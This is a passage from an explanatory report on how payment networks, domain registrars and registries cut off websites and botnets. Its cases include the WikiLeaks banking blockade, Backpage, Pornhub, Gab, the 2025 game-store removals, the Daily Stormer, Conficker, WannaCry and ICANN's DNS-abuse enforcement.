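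Fundraising by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, however, suggests that the blockade was reducing donations. A group of writers and activists set up this American charity in December 2012, partly to get around the blockade by collecting donations for WikiLeaks alongside several less controversial organizations. Its first campaign raised about $82,000 for WikiLeaks in seven weeks (Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2013). The German foundation had taken in almost €69,000, or $88,700, in all of 2012. Donors gave about seven times as much per day through the new charity, which could take cards. Publicity from the launch accounts for some of the difference, but many people evidently wanted to give and had not been doing so by the remaining routes.

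Those routes existed throughout. In the damages case described below, Valitor's lawyer Sigurður Guðjónsson argued that the blockade had caused no loss because there had always been other ways to donate, according to WL Central's *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013). The €400,000 in bank transfers partly supports his argument, as does WikiLeaks' donation page, which in October 2014 still invited supporters to post cheques to addresses in Australia, Brazil, France, Germany and Britain. But someone giving €25 on impulse is unlikely to post a cheque. A shop that loses its merchant account has to replace it at its own expense, whereas much of the extra time and bank fees fell on WikiLeaks' donors, and most of them seem to have given up.

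WikiLeaks' larger estimates of its losses are much less well supported than the 95% figure. By October 2011 Assange put the losses at €40–50 million, as Datamation reported. If the PayPal account had kept receiving money at the rate of the first four days of December 2010, it would have collected about €8 million by then. For Assange's figure to be right, donors would have had to give at five or six times that rate for more than ten months.

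### What happened to its publishing, and what Bitcoin replaced

WikiLeaks ran short of money gradually. In October 2011 it suspended publishing to concentrate on raising funds, DW's *Silenced* (2011) reported, and Assange warned that it might have to close by the end of the year, according to Satter's *Assange* (2011). It stayed open and published documents about surveillance companies that December. In 2012 it began releasing some five million emails from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, a release that International Business Times' *Julian Assange's WikiLeaks 'Barely Able to Cover Costs' as Donations Dry up* lists among that year's main campaigns.

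WikiLeaks kept operating by drawing on savings. The Wau Holland Foundation paid out only about €400,000 of the €1.3 million it received in 2010, which left roughly €900,000. In 2012 it spent a little over €392,000, nearly six times what it took in. By mid-2013 the foundation reported that donations since January had covered only essentials such as servers. The cutoff thus took about two years to leave WikiLeaks with only enough money for its running costs, and it never stopped the site from publishing for more than a few weeks. WikiLeaks released the Democratic National Committee's emails in 2016 and a large set of CIA hacking documents in 2017.

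Bitcoin contributed little during the blockade. Commentators suggested it as a substitute in December 2010, when the currency was less than two years old. Its inventor, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, asked WikiLeaks on a forum not to use it, because it would raise only "pocket change" and the attention could destroy the project. WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin in June 2011. Its main public donation address had received about 4,000 bitcoins by late 2017. A bitcoin was worth less than $14 throughout 2012, so at that year's prices they would have been worth less than $60,000, or about a tenth of WikiLeaks' spending that year.

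The coins became valuable only because their price later rose so much. In October 2017, Assange thanked the US government for pushing WikiLeaks into an investment that had returned more than 50,000%. How much WikiLeaks gained depends on how many coins it had kept, which he didn't say. Bitcoin also let people give without a company's approval, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation began accepting it in April 2013 after its donors asked. But companies still controlled the points where donors and shops exchanged it for ordinary money. In April 2018, WikiLeaks said that Coinbase, a large exchange, had closed the account of its online shop.

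### The Icelandic lawsuit

WikiLeaks and its payment partner, DataCell, recovered money from the blockade by suing Valitor, a small Icelandic company that connected merchants to Visa and Mastercard. *Wikileaks collectors' request denied* (Daðason, 2015) reports that DataCell, an Icelandic hosting business, agreed in October 2010 to run a card payment gateway for Sunshine Press. DataCell needed a contract with Valitor to take the cards, and Finextra dates that contract to June 2011. Valitor tested and approved the gateway, then closed it on 8 July 2011, within hours of the first donations. iTnews' *DataCell files complaint on payment shutdown* reported that Visa had ordered an end to DataCell's service.

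DataCell first tried competition law, complaining to the European Commission that Visa Europe, Mastercard Europe and American Express had broken EU rules. In November 2012, the Commission said an infringement was unlikely and the complaint didn't merit further investigation, according to NDTV's *Card firms' block on WikiLeaks did not break rules*. The European Parliament passed a resolution the same month asking for measures to stop card companies refusing such payments, but the Commission let the blocking continue, according to EDRi's *Iceland's Supreme Court lifted the financial blocking of Wikileaks* (2013).

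Contract law worked better. In July 2012, the Reykjavik District Court ruled that Valitor had broken its contract and ordered it to reopen the gateway within 14 days or pay ISK 800,000 (about $6,000) a day. Valitor appealed, but Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the order and the fine on 24 April 2013, giving it 15 days to comply. The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks scores big win against Visa* had pointed out after the first ruling that Visa and Mastercard might still refuse to let their cardholders pay DataCell, despite the order against Valitor. By July 2013, WL Central was reporting that both had ended their part of the blockade.

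A card network relies on local partners to carry out its decisions, and a court with power over a partner can therefore block those decisions. In the spam cases, Visa's rules bound a bank in Baku that was beyond the reach of American law. In the WikiLeaks case, an Icelandic court had power over Valitor, which could not obey both the court and Visa. But DataCell could sue only because Valitor had signed a contract and opened the gateway, so a seller that no one will sign up has no such claim.

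DataCell and Sunshine Press then asked for ISK 9 billion in damages, about €50 million of it for lost donations. In February 2015 they asked a court in Reykjanes to declare Valitor insolvent for not paying, but it refused. Valitor called it absurd that companies with no income in their accounts could have lost billions. WikiLeaks spokesman Kristinn Hrafnsson replied that the few hours of donations had gone into an escrow account and reached WikiLeaks only much later.

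The Reykjavik District Court awarded DataCell and Sunshine Press ISK 1.2 billion, about $10 million, on 24 April 2019, according to Arion Bank's *Based on the conclusion of the District Court* (2019). Arion, which owned Valitor, said that Valitor's board would decide whether to appeal. Valitor eventually paid. The *Valitor* chapter of Arion's 2019 annual report lists the damages among that year's costs, and the *Financial results* chapter records them at the full ISK 1.2 billion. The court had plainly rejected the argument that there was no loss because donors had other ways to give, though it awarded only about 13% of the claim. The award came almost eight years after the gateway closed, too late to have kept WikiLeaks publishing.

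### Backpage, Pornhub and Gab

Later cutoffs targeted businesses that relied on sales rather than donations, and these businesses responded in very different ways. The owners of Backpage, a classified-ad site with a large adult section, fought the cutoff. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, believed that many of its ads were for prostitution, some of it involving trafficked children. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, asking them to stop letting people pay for the ads with their cards. He reminded them of banks' duty to report suspicious transactions and asked for a contact person to discuss what they were doing. Both companies withdrew within about two days, and American Express had already left.

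Backpage made many of its adult ads free, accepted other forms of payment, and sued Sheriff Dart. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court found that he had used his office to threaten the card companies, and ordered him to stop. Judge Richard Posner noted that Dart could have tried to prosecute or sue Backpage, and that he had earlier sued Craigslist over similar ads and lost. The evidence against Dart included an internal email in which a card company employee compared his approach to blackmail.

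Backpage's victory did not restore its card payments. The court could stop Dart from threatening Visa, but it could not require Visa to do business with Backpage. According to the later federal indictment, Backpage's managers used shell companies whose bank accounts had no obvious link to the site, and took cheques and cryptocurrency. The site survived for nearly three years after the cutoff. It closed its adult section in January 2017 under pressure from a Senate investigation, and the FBI seized the site in April 2018.

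Pornhub's owners gave in much more quickly. In December 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of child abuse and rape on the site, and campaign groups that had been pressing the card companies for months took up his article. Pornhub announced within days that only verified users could upload. Visa and Mastercard still stopped payments on 10 December, and a few days later Pornhub removed every video from an unverified account. Journalists saw the site's own video count fall from more than 13 million to about 4 million.

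Pornhub survived partly because it earned much of its money from advertising, which did not depend on visitors' cards. In 2022, after a federal judge allowed a woman's lawsuit against Visa to proceed, Visa and Mastercard also suspended payments to the advertising arm of Pornhub's owner, MindGeek. An investment firm bought MindGeek in 2023, and the company changed its name to Aylo. Pornhub remained one of the most visited sites in the world. Mastercard's broader response to the dispute probably mattered more, because it applied to every adult site that accepted its cards. From October 2021, Mastercard required banks serving these sites to make sure that the sites checked the age and identity of the people shown and reviewed content before publishing it.

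By contrast, Gab, a social network popular with white supremacists, changed almost nothing. According to *Defunding Hate* (Tusikov, 2019), PayPal dropped 34 organizations that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, had identified as hate groups, but only after the violent march in Charlottesville in August 2017. Google removed Gab from its app store that month, but PayPal kept it as a customer for another 14 months, until a man who had posted on Gab killed eleven people in a Pittsburgh synagogue. PayPal said it had already been closing the account.

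Tusikov argues that the largest payment companies can "effectively defund" a target because so few alternatives exist. That claim fits poorly with what happened to Gab, which kept running, took cheques and bitcoin, and later built its own payment service. Tusikov is more convincing on how unevenly PayPal enforced its policy. In 2015, PayPal asked the Southern Poverty Law Center for a list of far-right groups raising money through its service, and two months later it was still processing payments for some of them. PayPal's terms let it drop a user at any time without notice, so a customer may never learn why it was cut off, or why a similar group was not.

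### Steam, itch.io and Civitai

In 2025 the same kind of pressure reached video games. In July, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of women and girls, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop processing sales for stores that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, the largest store for computer games, already faced objections from its payment partners. That month its owner, Valve, banned content that might violate the rules of "payment processors and related card networks and banks", and removed a large number of adult games.

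Itch.io, a much smaller store for independent developers, reacted more drastically. On 24 July it hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them. This affected thousands of pages, many of them unrelated to the themes in the letter. A week later it began to list free adult games again, since they don't require a payment company. Stripe had told Itch.io that the restrictions on sexual content came from Stripe's banking partners.

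Players protested by phoning Visa and Mastercard, and the companies' replies showed how hard it is to find out who makes such a decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve said that Mastercard had never spoken to it directly, but that payment processors and their banks had, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or could damage its brand. Valve said it had sent them its policy of selling any lawful game, and they had rejected it. Both companies' statements can be true, because a card network writes a vague rule and the acquiring bank, which would pay the fine, interprets it cautiously, so each company can attribute the decision to another.

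Both stores survived because they removed the products that had drawn objections and kept selling everything else. Those games were a small part of Steam's business, and losing card payments would have cost it far more than losing the games. The losses fell on the developers, who had no contract with Visa, Mastercard or the banks and no way to appeal to them.

Civitai, an AI image platform, also tried removing content but still lost its card processor in May 2025. In April it had banned several kinds of extreme sexual imagery to satisfy its payment companies. Civitai said the processor left because the site still allowed lawful adult content. In the same week, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which users had often used to make sexual images without consent. It told users to stock up on its site currency before card payments ended, and kept running with other ways to pay.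 It is the clearest 2025 case of a seller that complied and was cut off anyway. A processor may want to leave a whole category of business, in which case removing some content doesn't help.

### When official pressure is unlawful

US law treats an official who threatens a payment company very differently from a campaigner who does the same. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided unanimously by the Supreme Court in May 2024. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, issued letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of working with the NRA and other gun groups. The NRA also alleged that she had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Several insurers cut their ties.

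The Court held that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress speech. A plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, a reasonable listener would take as a threat of government action. Judges look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA had described enough for its case to continue, but in July 2025 the appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

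Dart's letters easily meet this test, but the WikiLeaks case is harder. Lieberman chaired a powerful committee but could not fine PayPal or revoke its licences, and PayPal denied that any official had contacted it. WikiLeaks would also have had to show that the official caused the cutoff. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court held that people who blamed federal officials for social media companies' removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, because they hadn't tied particular removals to particular officials. That link is difficult to prove when a payment company denies acting on pressure, unless its internal emails are disclosed, as they were in the Backpage case.

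None of this restrains Collective Shout, Kristof or the Southern Poverty Law Center. Private groups have a right to ask a company to drop a customer, and the First Amendment doesn't stop the company from agreeing.

The American government has since begun to press in the opposite direction, against "debanking", the popular name for a bank's refusal to serve a customer because of its politics or line of business. Complaints go back at least to Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department programme begun in 2013, in which prosecutors sought out banks that handled payments for payday lenders and other sellers the prosecutors considered prone to fraud. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which covers restrictions based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business that the provider disfavours for political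 reasons. It told federal bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, look for past cases of debanking, and penalize banks where the law allows.

Regulators had begun acting on this before the order and went further after it. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule that would bar their examiners from criticizing a bank over its customers' reputations. That December, the Comptroller's office reported preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries, including firearms, oil and gas, cryptocurrency and adult entertainment, between 2020 and 2023.

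For an online seller, the order gives less protection than its title suggests. It directs government agencies and creates no right to sue, so a dropped seller can complain to a regulator but can't enforce the order in court. The regulators it instructs supervise banks, but Visa and Mastercard are not banks and write their own rules. A bank that closes an account because of chargebacks, fraud or a card network's rule can call that a commercial reason. In Valve's account of 2025, the banks cited such a rule, Mastercard's rule on brand damage. Barring examiners from asking about a bank's reputation doesn't change that rule or the fine the bank would pay for breaking it.

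## Domain names: how registrars and registries take down websites and botnets

WikiLeaks lost its payment companies and stayed online with little money. A site that loses its domain name keeps its files, host and merchant account, but people who type its address don't reach it. When Levchenko and colleagues compared registrars with banks in 2011, they judged domain names a less effective target, since a spam shop could buy another for under a dollar. A site with regular readers has more to lose, because its readers, search engines and links on other sites all use the old address. Some software depends even more on domain names, because its author wrote a particular name, or a formula for generating names, into the code.

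### What a suspension changes

The registry leaves a suspended domain name out of its master list, which points browsers to the name servers that hold each name's details. The owner keeps the registration, but browsers that look up the name get no usable answer.

ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* describes two codes that take a domain name offline. A registrar sets clientHold to tell the registry not to publish the name. The "client" is the registrar, which is a customer of the registry. Afnic, which runs France's .fr, gives the example of a registrar in a commercial dispute with the name's owner. A registry can set serverHold on its own authority, and its codes take precedence over the registrar's.

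The visitor sees a browser error page with a message that the server can't be found, but no reason why. Email to addresses at the domain also stops arriving. The .com registry updates its list within minutes, but the services that look up names for internet users store old answers to save time. They may keep a .com entry for up to two days, so some visitors lose the site at once while others can still reach it the next day.

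After a domain is suspended, the server keeps running its programs and can still make outgoing connections. A host can delete a single page, but a registrar can only take down every page under the name, along with its email, because the registry's list has one entry for the whole name.

What the owner can do next depends on who acted:

| Who acts | What it does | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
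| Company running the name servers | Stops answering questions about the name | Choose other name servers and keep the name |
| Registrar | Has the registry stop publishing the name | Move the name to another registrar, if the first one releases it |
| Registry | Stops publishing the name itself | Buy a name under a different ending |
| Court | Orders a registrar or registry to suspend the name or hand it over | Appeal, or buy a name that the court can't reach |

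Moving a domain name to a new registrar requires the old registrar's cooperation. The old registrar has to remove any transfer lock, a code that makes the registry reject a move, and give the owner a password to pass to the new registrar. A registrar that wants to drop a customer usually does this. If it instead keeps the name locked and on hold, the owner can end up paying for an address that doesn't work.

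A registry's suspension effectively disables a domain name, and switching registrars doesn't help, because every registrar sells .com names from the same list. Courts can also use the registry to seize names bought through foreign registrars. In 2012, American prosecutors seized the .com name of the gambling site Bodog, which its owners had bought through a Canadian registrar. The prosecutors didn't need the registrar's cooperation, because VeriSign, which runs .com, is an American company and had to obey the warrant. In such seizures the registry usually redirects the name instead of removing it, so visitors see a government notice.

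According to ICANN, the owner of a deleted name has 30 days to recover it, and about five days later the registry releases it for anyone to buy. Suspension instead prevents anyone from using or registering the name for as long as the existing registration lasts, which matters when thousands of infected computers are still looking it up.

### The Daily Stormer in August 2017

On 12 August 2017, a man drove a car into people protesting against a far-right march in Charlottesville and killed Heather Heyer. The Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi site, published an article abusing her. ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer* reports that GoDaddy, the site's registrar, dropped it after a public outcry over the article. GoDaddy gave the site 24 hours to find another provider, according to Tom's Hardware. Press reports often called GoDaddy the site's host, but it had supplied only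 the domain name.

On 14 August, the site's owner moved the name to Google, which also sold domain names. Google cancelled the registration within hours and put the name on hold, so the owner could no longer take it elsewhere, as GoDaddy had invited him to do. ICANN's transfer policy would have let a registrar refuse the move anyway, because the name had changed registrars less than 60 days before.

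The site next appeared under a Russian domain name, still protected by Cloudflare. On 16 August, Cloudflare ended the account and stopped answering lookups for the site's names. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. Russia's internet regulator then asked for the Russian name to be removed. A few days later, the registrar Namecheap deleted names the site had bought from it, saying the site's content incited violence. Fortune (2017) reported that ordinary browsers could not reach the site by 18 August.

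Prince thought he had done something dangerous. In an email to staff, quoted in Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*, he wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided someone shouldn't be allowed on the internet, and that "No one should have that power." His public post explained his reasons at more length.

Cloudflare had long argued that dropping a customer achieves little, because the content stays on its host and only becomes slower and easier to attack. Prince now doubted this. He wrote that attacks had grown so large that a site that upset anyone would go offline unless a company with a very large network protected it. The first requests to drop the Daily Stormer had come from hackers who wanted Cloudflare gone so they could attack the site. If Cloudflare complied, the hackers would in effect be deciding what people could read.

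He also objected that nobody could have predicted the decision. To him, due process meant that people could know a system's rules before taking part in it, and that decisions were public and not arbitrary. He believed that courts, legislators and police had the legitimacy to restrict content and that companies did not. Cloudflare had stated in its transparency reports since 2013 that it had never ended a customer's account because of political pressure, and Prince expected that it would now be harder to refuse a government that wanted a site taken down. He listed eleven kinds of company that could regulate content, from hosts and registrars to browsers, and said that he didn't know which of them should. Cloudflare faced the same question in 2022 over the harassment forum Kiwi Farms.

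Fortune reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that registrars and security services often have few competitors. That describes security services better than registrars. Several hundred registrars operated in 2017, and the Daily Stormer went through only a handful of them in two weeks. The site struggled to stay registered because the registrars all knew about the same news coverage.

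The site also opened an address on Tor, a network that hides where its users and servers are. Tor addresses end in .onion and come from a cryptographic key that the site's owner generates. No registrar or registry is involved, so no company can suspend the address. The Tor Project, which maintains the software, condemned the site and said it could not remove it. But readers need a special browser and the address, which ordinary search engines don't list. People who had followed links from Facebook would probably not make the effort.

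The Daily Stormer was on the dark web only part of the time, though New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* described it in November 2017 as having gone there. It kept reappearing under new domain names with different country codes, and by 2018 it was publishing at an ordinary address again. It was still running in August 2019, when a federal court ordered its publisher, Andrew Anglin, to pay $14 million to a Montana woman whom he had told his readers to harass.

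It is hard to establish how many readers the site kept. Services that rank websites by traffic track domain names, so each move interrupted the record, and they can't count visits through Tor. The cutoffs took away the site's established name and made it hard to find for weeks at a time, but they did not close it. The people most committed to it had the most reason to look for the new address.

PayPal dropped the social network Gab after the Pittsburgh synagogue murders in October 2018, and the same weekend Gab's registrar, GoDaddy, gave it 24 hours to move. Gab also lost its host and was offline for about a week. It came back at the same address, gab.com, through Epik, a smaller registrar whose chief executive defended the decision to take it on. Unlike the Daily Stormer, Gab kept the use of its name, because it needed only one willing registrar and found one in time.

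### Conficker: blocking names before anyone buys them

If a botnet's software contains one fixed name, a registrar can cut the operator off by suspending it. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, avoided this with a list of names that changed every day. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, and it worked like this:

1. Each infected computer ran a formula that produced 250 nonsense names a day under five endings, including .com and .info. A version released in late December used eight endings.
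2. The author ran the same formula, and had only to buy one of the names and put new instructions on a server there.
3. The infected computers tried the names on their lists and ran any file they found, provided that it carried the author's cryptographic signature.

Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate each day's names in advance. But they had to secure all 250, because the author needed only one. They began by buying names from registrars like any other customer. Buying 500 names a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily for the foreseeable future, according to CircleID (2009).

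In November 2008, a hosting company used by the spam botnet Srizbi went offline, and the computers it had infected began looking up automatically generated domain names to find new servers. The security firm FireEye bought the names before the operators could and kept them out for about two weeks. Then FireEye ran short of money, and the operators regained control.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how defenders solved this the second time. In February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN and several registries and security firms formed a working group. ICANN waived its fees, and the registries themselves blocked the names. By 12 February, when the group announced itself, it had secured every name for the next ten days.

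The worm's author responded within about two weeks with Conficker C, which drew on a new list of 50,000 domain names each day. The names were spread across some 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. ICANN staff contacted the registries one by one, sometimes with out-of-date contact details. In ICANN's own account, *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello (2010) reports that some registries would not block names without a court order. Because the list changed daily, a delay of one day was enough to let a name through. He concludes that blocking names in advance "does not scale".

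The larger list made things harder for the defenders, but also for the author, because each computer infected with Conficker C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, or 1%. If the author bought one name, about 1% of the computers would find it that day. With k names, the share is roughly 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so reaching half of them would take 69 names. Under the earlier versions, any name the defenders missed was on every infected computer's list. Some members of the working group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to wear them out, and that the real threat was another new feature, which let infected computers pass files directly to one another.

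Some of the random names also matched real ones. One day's list in March 2009 included an address that belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of infected computers could have slowed or crashed its site. Southwest redirected the address to one of the working group's servers. In a few cases the group shut down a legitimate site by mistake and restored it after the owner complained. According to some analysts, China's registry took over names that already had owners without checking who the owners were.

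In March, the working group missed two domain names, and more computers collected Conficker C from them. The Rendon Group estimates that nearly a million computers changed versions in total. On 1 April, the first day Conficker C used its 50,000-name lists, the group had blocked every name and nothing happened. About a week later, Conficker's author reached the Conficker C computers through the feature that let them pass files to each other, and installed one program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100.

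The group's members regarded keeping the author away from the remaining computers as their main success, but this is their own judgement, since the Rendon Group's study relies on interviews with 15 of them. The author used the two names the group missed, which suggests that the blocking mattered. But according to the study, the author didn't seem to be trying very hard and may have been put off by the attention. No new version appeared after April 2009, so nobody learned whether the group could have held out against a more determined opponent.

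### Six years after the takedown

Defenders pointed many of the Conficker names at their own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded every computer that contacted them for instructions. This produced an unusually long record of what happens to a botnet after it loses its operator. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the records from February 2009 to September 2014. The attackers had abandoned the botnet early, so changes in its size reflected people cleaning or replacing their computers.

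They did so slowly. By one estimate, about seven million computers were infected in October 2009, and nearly a million still were when Asghari and colleagues wrote. Infections appeared to decline more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran the old Windows XP system. Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Ireland, had set up centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines. The researchers compared 62 countries and found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more.

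These counts are estimates because a sinkhole records internet addresses, and many providers change a customer's address often. Counting addresses over several days can overstate the number of computers tenfold. Asghari and colleagues counted addresses hour by hour to limit the error, and compared trends between countries instead of relying on raw totals.

Defenders controlled the domain names and could see the infected computers, but they couldn't tell the computers to remove the worm because it accepted only files signed by its author. Someone had to clean each machine, and most owners didn't know theirs was infected. Some internet providers may also have thought a botnet without an operator was too harmless to bother their customers about.

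The computers still infected with Conficker were open to other criminals, because their owners had not fixed the weakness that let it in. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, a botnet that police and security firms had tried to sinkhole in 2014. Asghari and colleagues called that attempt more of a tug of war than a takedown. The Conficker defenders also had to keep blocking domain names indefinitely, since a lapse could have given its author control of millions of computers again.

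### WannaCry: registering a name to stop a worm

The WannaCry worm spread around the world on 12 May 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment in Bitcoin. It disrupted hospitals across Britain. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins recounts in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he noticed the worm repeatedly trying to reach an unregistered domain with a long nonsense name. He registered it for £8.50, according to TechCentral, and pointed it at a sinkhole to measure the outbreak.

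Buying the domain name stopped the WannaCry worm. The worm tried to contact the domain before doing anything else and went ahead only if it got no response. Once the domain responded, each new copy shut itself down. Computers already encrypted stayed encrypted (Hackaday, 2017).

WannaCry was unusual in that it stopped its attack if it got an answer from a domain name that shouldn't have existed. It is uncertain why its creators included this check. Hackaday explained it as a way to detect researchers, who often run malware in a sealed test environment that answers every request. Hutchins came to favour this explanation. Others thought the check was a deliberate off switch. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) pointed out that researchers routinely register names they find in malware, so somebody was bound to buy this one soon.

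The WannaCry kill switch works only while its domain name responds. In March 2018, the security firm Kryptos Logic recorded about 100 million attempts to connect to the name from 2.7 million internet addresses, Bisson (2018) reports. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage* quotes the firm as recording 2.7 million attempts from about 220,000 addresses on a later day. Registrars normally suspend names that malware uses, but suspending this one would have reactivated the worm. A company that blocked the name on its own network would also have reactivated the worm there.

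Others soon circulated altered copies. By 15 May, Check Point Research had found one that checked a different name and had registered that name too (*WannaCry*, 2017). Later copies skipped the check. The security company Sophos blocked 4.3 million infection attempts in August 2019 and counted almost 7,000 variants, according to Computer Weekly. Few did serious damage, because the part that encrypts files was corrupt in the samples Sophos tested. Copies also avoided computers that already had the worm, so a broken copy protected its host from a working one. Sophos saw the original, working version only 40 times.

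In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Sophos's report on these variants, Mackenzie called the discovery a "lucky break". Buying one domain halted the first outbreak because the malware's creators had put a stop condition in the code. The respite lasted because nobody spread an effective version without that condition.

### When losing a name stops software

The outcome in each case depended on what the software did when a lookup failed or succeeded:

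| How the software used names | Example | What others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up names to get orders | Conficker A and B | Blocked the names | No new orders, but computers stayed infected and could infect others |
| Looked up names and also passed files between computers | Conficker C | Blocked the names | The author sent files by the other route |
| Quit if a name answered | WannaCry | Registered the name | New copies stopped wherever they could reach it |
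| Served readers at a name | The Daily Stormer | Suspended the name | Readers lost the site, but its files remained |

Taking away a domain name therefore stops a program only if the program needs an answer from that name to continue and has no substitute. A phone app that loads every screen from its maker's server through a single built-in name would fail as soon as that name stopped working. A program that starts only after a licence server approves it would stop working the next time it requested approval. Malware writers avoid this dependence, but ordinary businesses accept it because they don't expect to lose their names.

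Software that only makes outgoing connections is the least exposed to domain suspensions. A program on a rented server can read websites, send requests and place orders without its own domain name, and an AI agent working through other companies' services usually works this way. Suspending domain names would affect it only if the services it used lost theirs. Infected computers in a botnet can also keep following their last instructions after the operator is cut off from them, and some instructions, such as sending spam, may still cause harm.

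### What ICANN requires

Until 2024, ICANN's contracts required registrars to investigate reports of abuse and respond appropriately, but specified much less about what the response had to achieve. New clauses took effect on 5 April 2024 in section 3.18 of the registrar agreement and section 4 of Specification 6 in the registry agreement. According to ICANN's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Program*, registrars and registries must now act against DNS abuse when the evidence is good enough. DNS abuse means malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to false sites) and spam that delivers any of these.

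The definition leaves out most of what the websites in this section did, such as publishing neo-Nazi articles or offering counterfeit goods and pirated software. A registrar can still drop these customers under its own terms, as GoDaddy did, but ICANN doesn't require it to. The new clauses also let a registrar choose between suspending a name and getting the owner to remove the harmful pages. Removal is often better when criminals have broken into an honest business's site, because suspension would punish the victim.

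The clauses apply to endings such as .com and .org, whose registry contracts with ICANN include them. National endings such as .ru follow their own countries' rules. The Conficker group had the most difficulty with national registries, and the 2024 duties would not have solved that problem.

Enforcement began quickly and then slowed, to judge by the number of investigations:

| Period | Investigations since April 2024 | New ones per month |
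|---|---|---|
| To 5 October 2024 | 192 | 32 |
| To 5 December 2025 | 463 | About 19 |
| To 5 April 2026 | Nearly 530 | About 17 |

The first total comes from ICANN. The second comes from Leticia Castillo, who leads the team that enforces the abuse rules at ICANN (2026). She also reported four formal breach notices. ICANN issued a fifth in January over a registrar's failure to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 names allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. That case fell under other abuse rules, because such fraud isn't DNS abuse in itself. The third total comes from *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of ICANN's June 2026 update by the registrar NiceNIC. According to the summary, ICANN had resolved more than 480 of the cases, and those cases had led to action against more than 25,000 names.

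A falling number of cases could mean that registrars had improved, that people complained less or that ICANN took on larger cases. The number of names per case suggests that cases did get larger. In the first six months, 154 resolved cases led to more than 2,700 suspensions, or about 18 per case, compared with about 52 names per case over two years. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* warns that more complaints don't necessarily mean more abuse, and that more compliance cases don't automatically mean stronger enforcement. A "resolved" case may also have ended without action, because ICANN closes cases in which the registrar had no usable evidence of abuse, according to its *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting*.

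Few ICANN cases each month end with a registrar suspending or deactivating a name to stop DNS abuse. ICANN closed nine cases this way in December 2025 (ICANN, 2025) and 23 in July 2026 (ICANN, 2026). One case can involve many names, but registrars clearly do most of their suspending without ICANN's involvement. In April 2026 alone, the registrar NiceNIC received reports about 10,314 names and suspended 8,160 of them, or 79% (NiceNIC, 2026). ICANN's investigations took two years to produce action against about three times as many. NiceNIC published its own figures, and nobody appears to have audited them. The large number of abusive names may also reflect who buys from NiceNIC as much as how well it responds.

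NiceNIC said its average response time was two days. Much of the harm from a phishing message happens soon after it arrives, so suspending the domain two days later protects only the people who open the message late. The criminals can then buy another name, as the spam shops did in 2011. A two-day delay matters less for a botnet with one fixed control name, because the infected computers still rely on that name when the suspension takes effect.

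In principle, ICANN has considerable power over registrars because it can end their accreditation, and with it their right to sell names in these endings. In April 2026 it sent termination notices to eleven registrars that had failed to correct earlier breaches, according to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026). Registrars also lose accreditation over unpaid fees and other contract breaches, so these notices are poor evidence of how strictly ICANN applies the abuse rules. ICANN also audits registries. CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* reports that an audit published that month covered 21 endings over the year to October 2025.

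In 2026, ICANN staff proposed choosing registrars and registries for review based on how much abuse they had, rather than only waiting for complaints. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) would measure success partly by whether reported names stayed up for less time over the following two quarters. It left the target reduction blank until ICANN had established a baseline.

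## Attack protection and network access: Cloudflare, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

A site that keeps its domain name, server and income can still go offline if attackers flood it with traffic. DDoS protection companies filter out these floods, so dropping a hated site can expose it to attack. Network carriers, which move traffic between parts of the internet, can refuse to carry the site's traffic at all. Both kinds of company dropped Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, in late 2022, while researchers were recording its activity almost in real time.

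### How attack protection works

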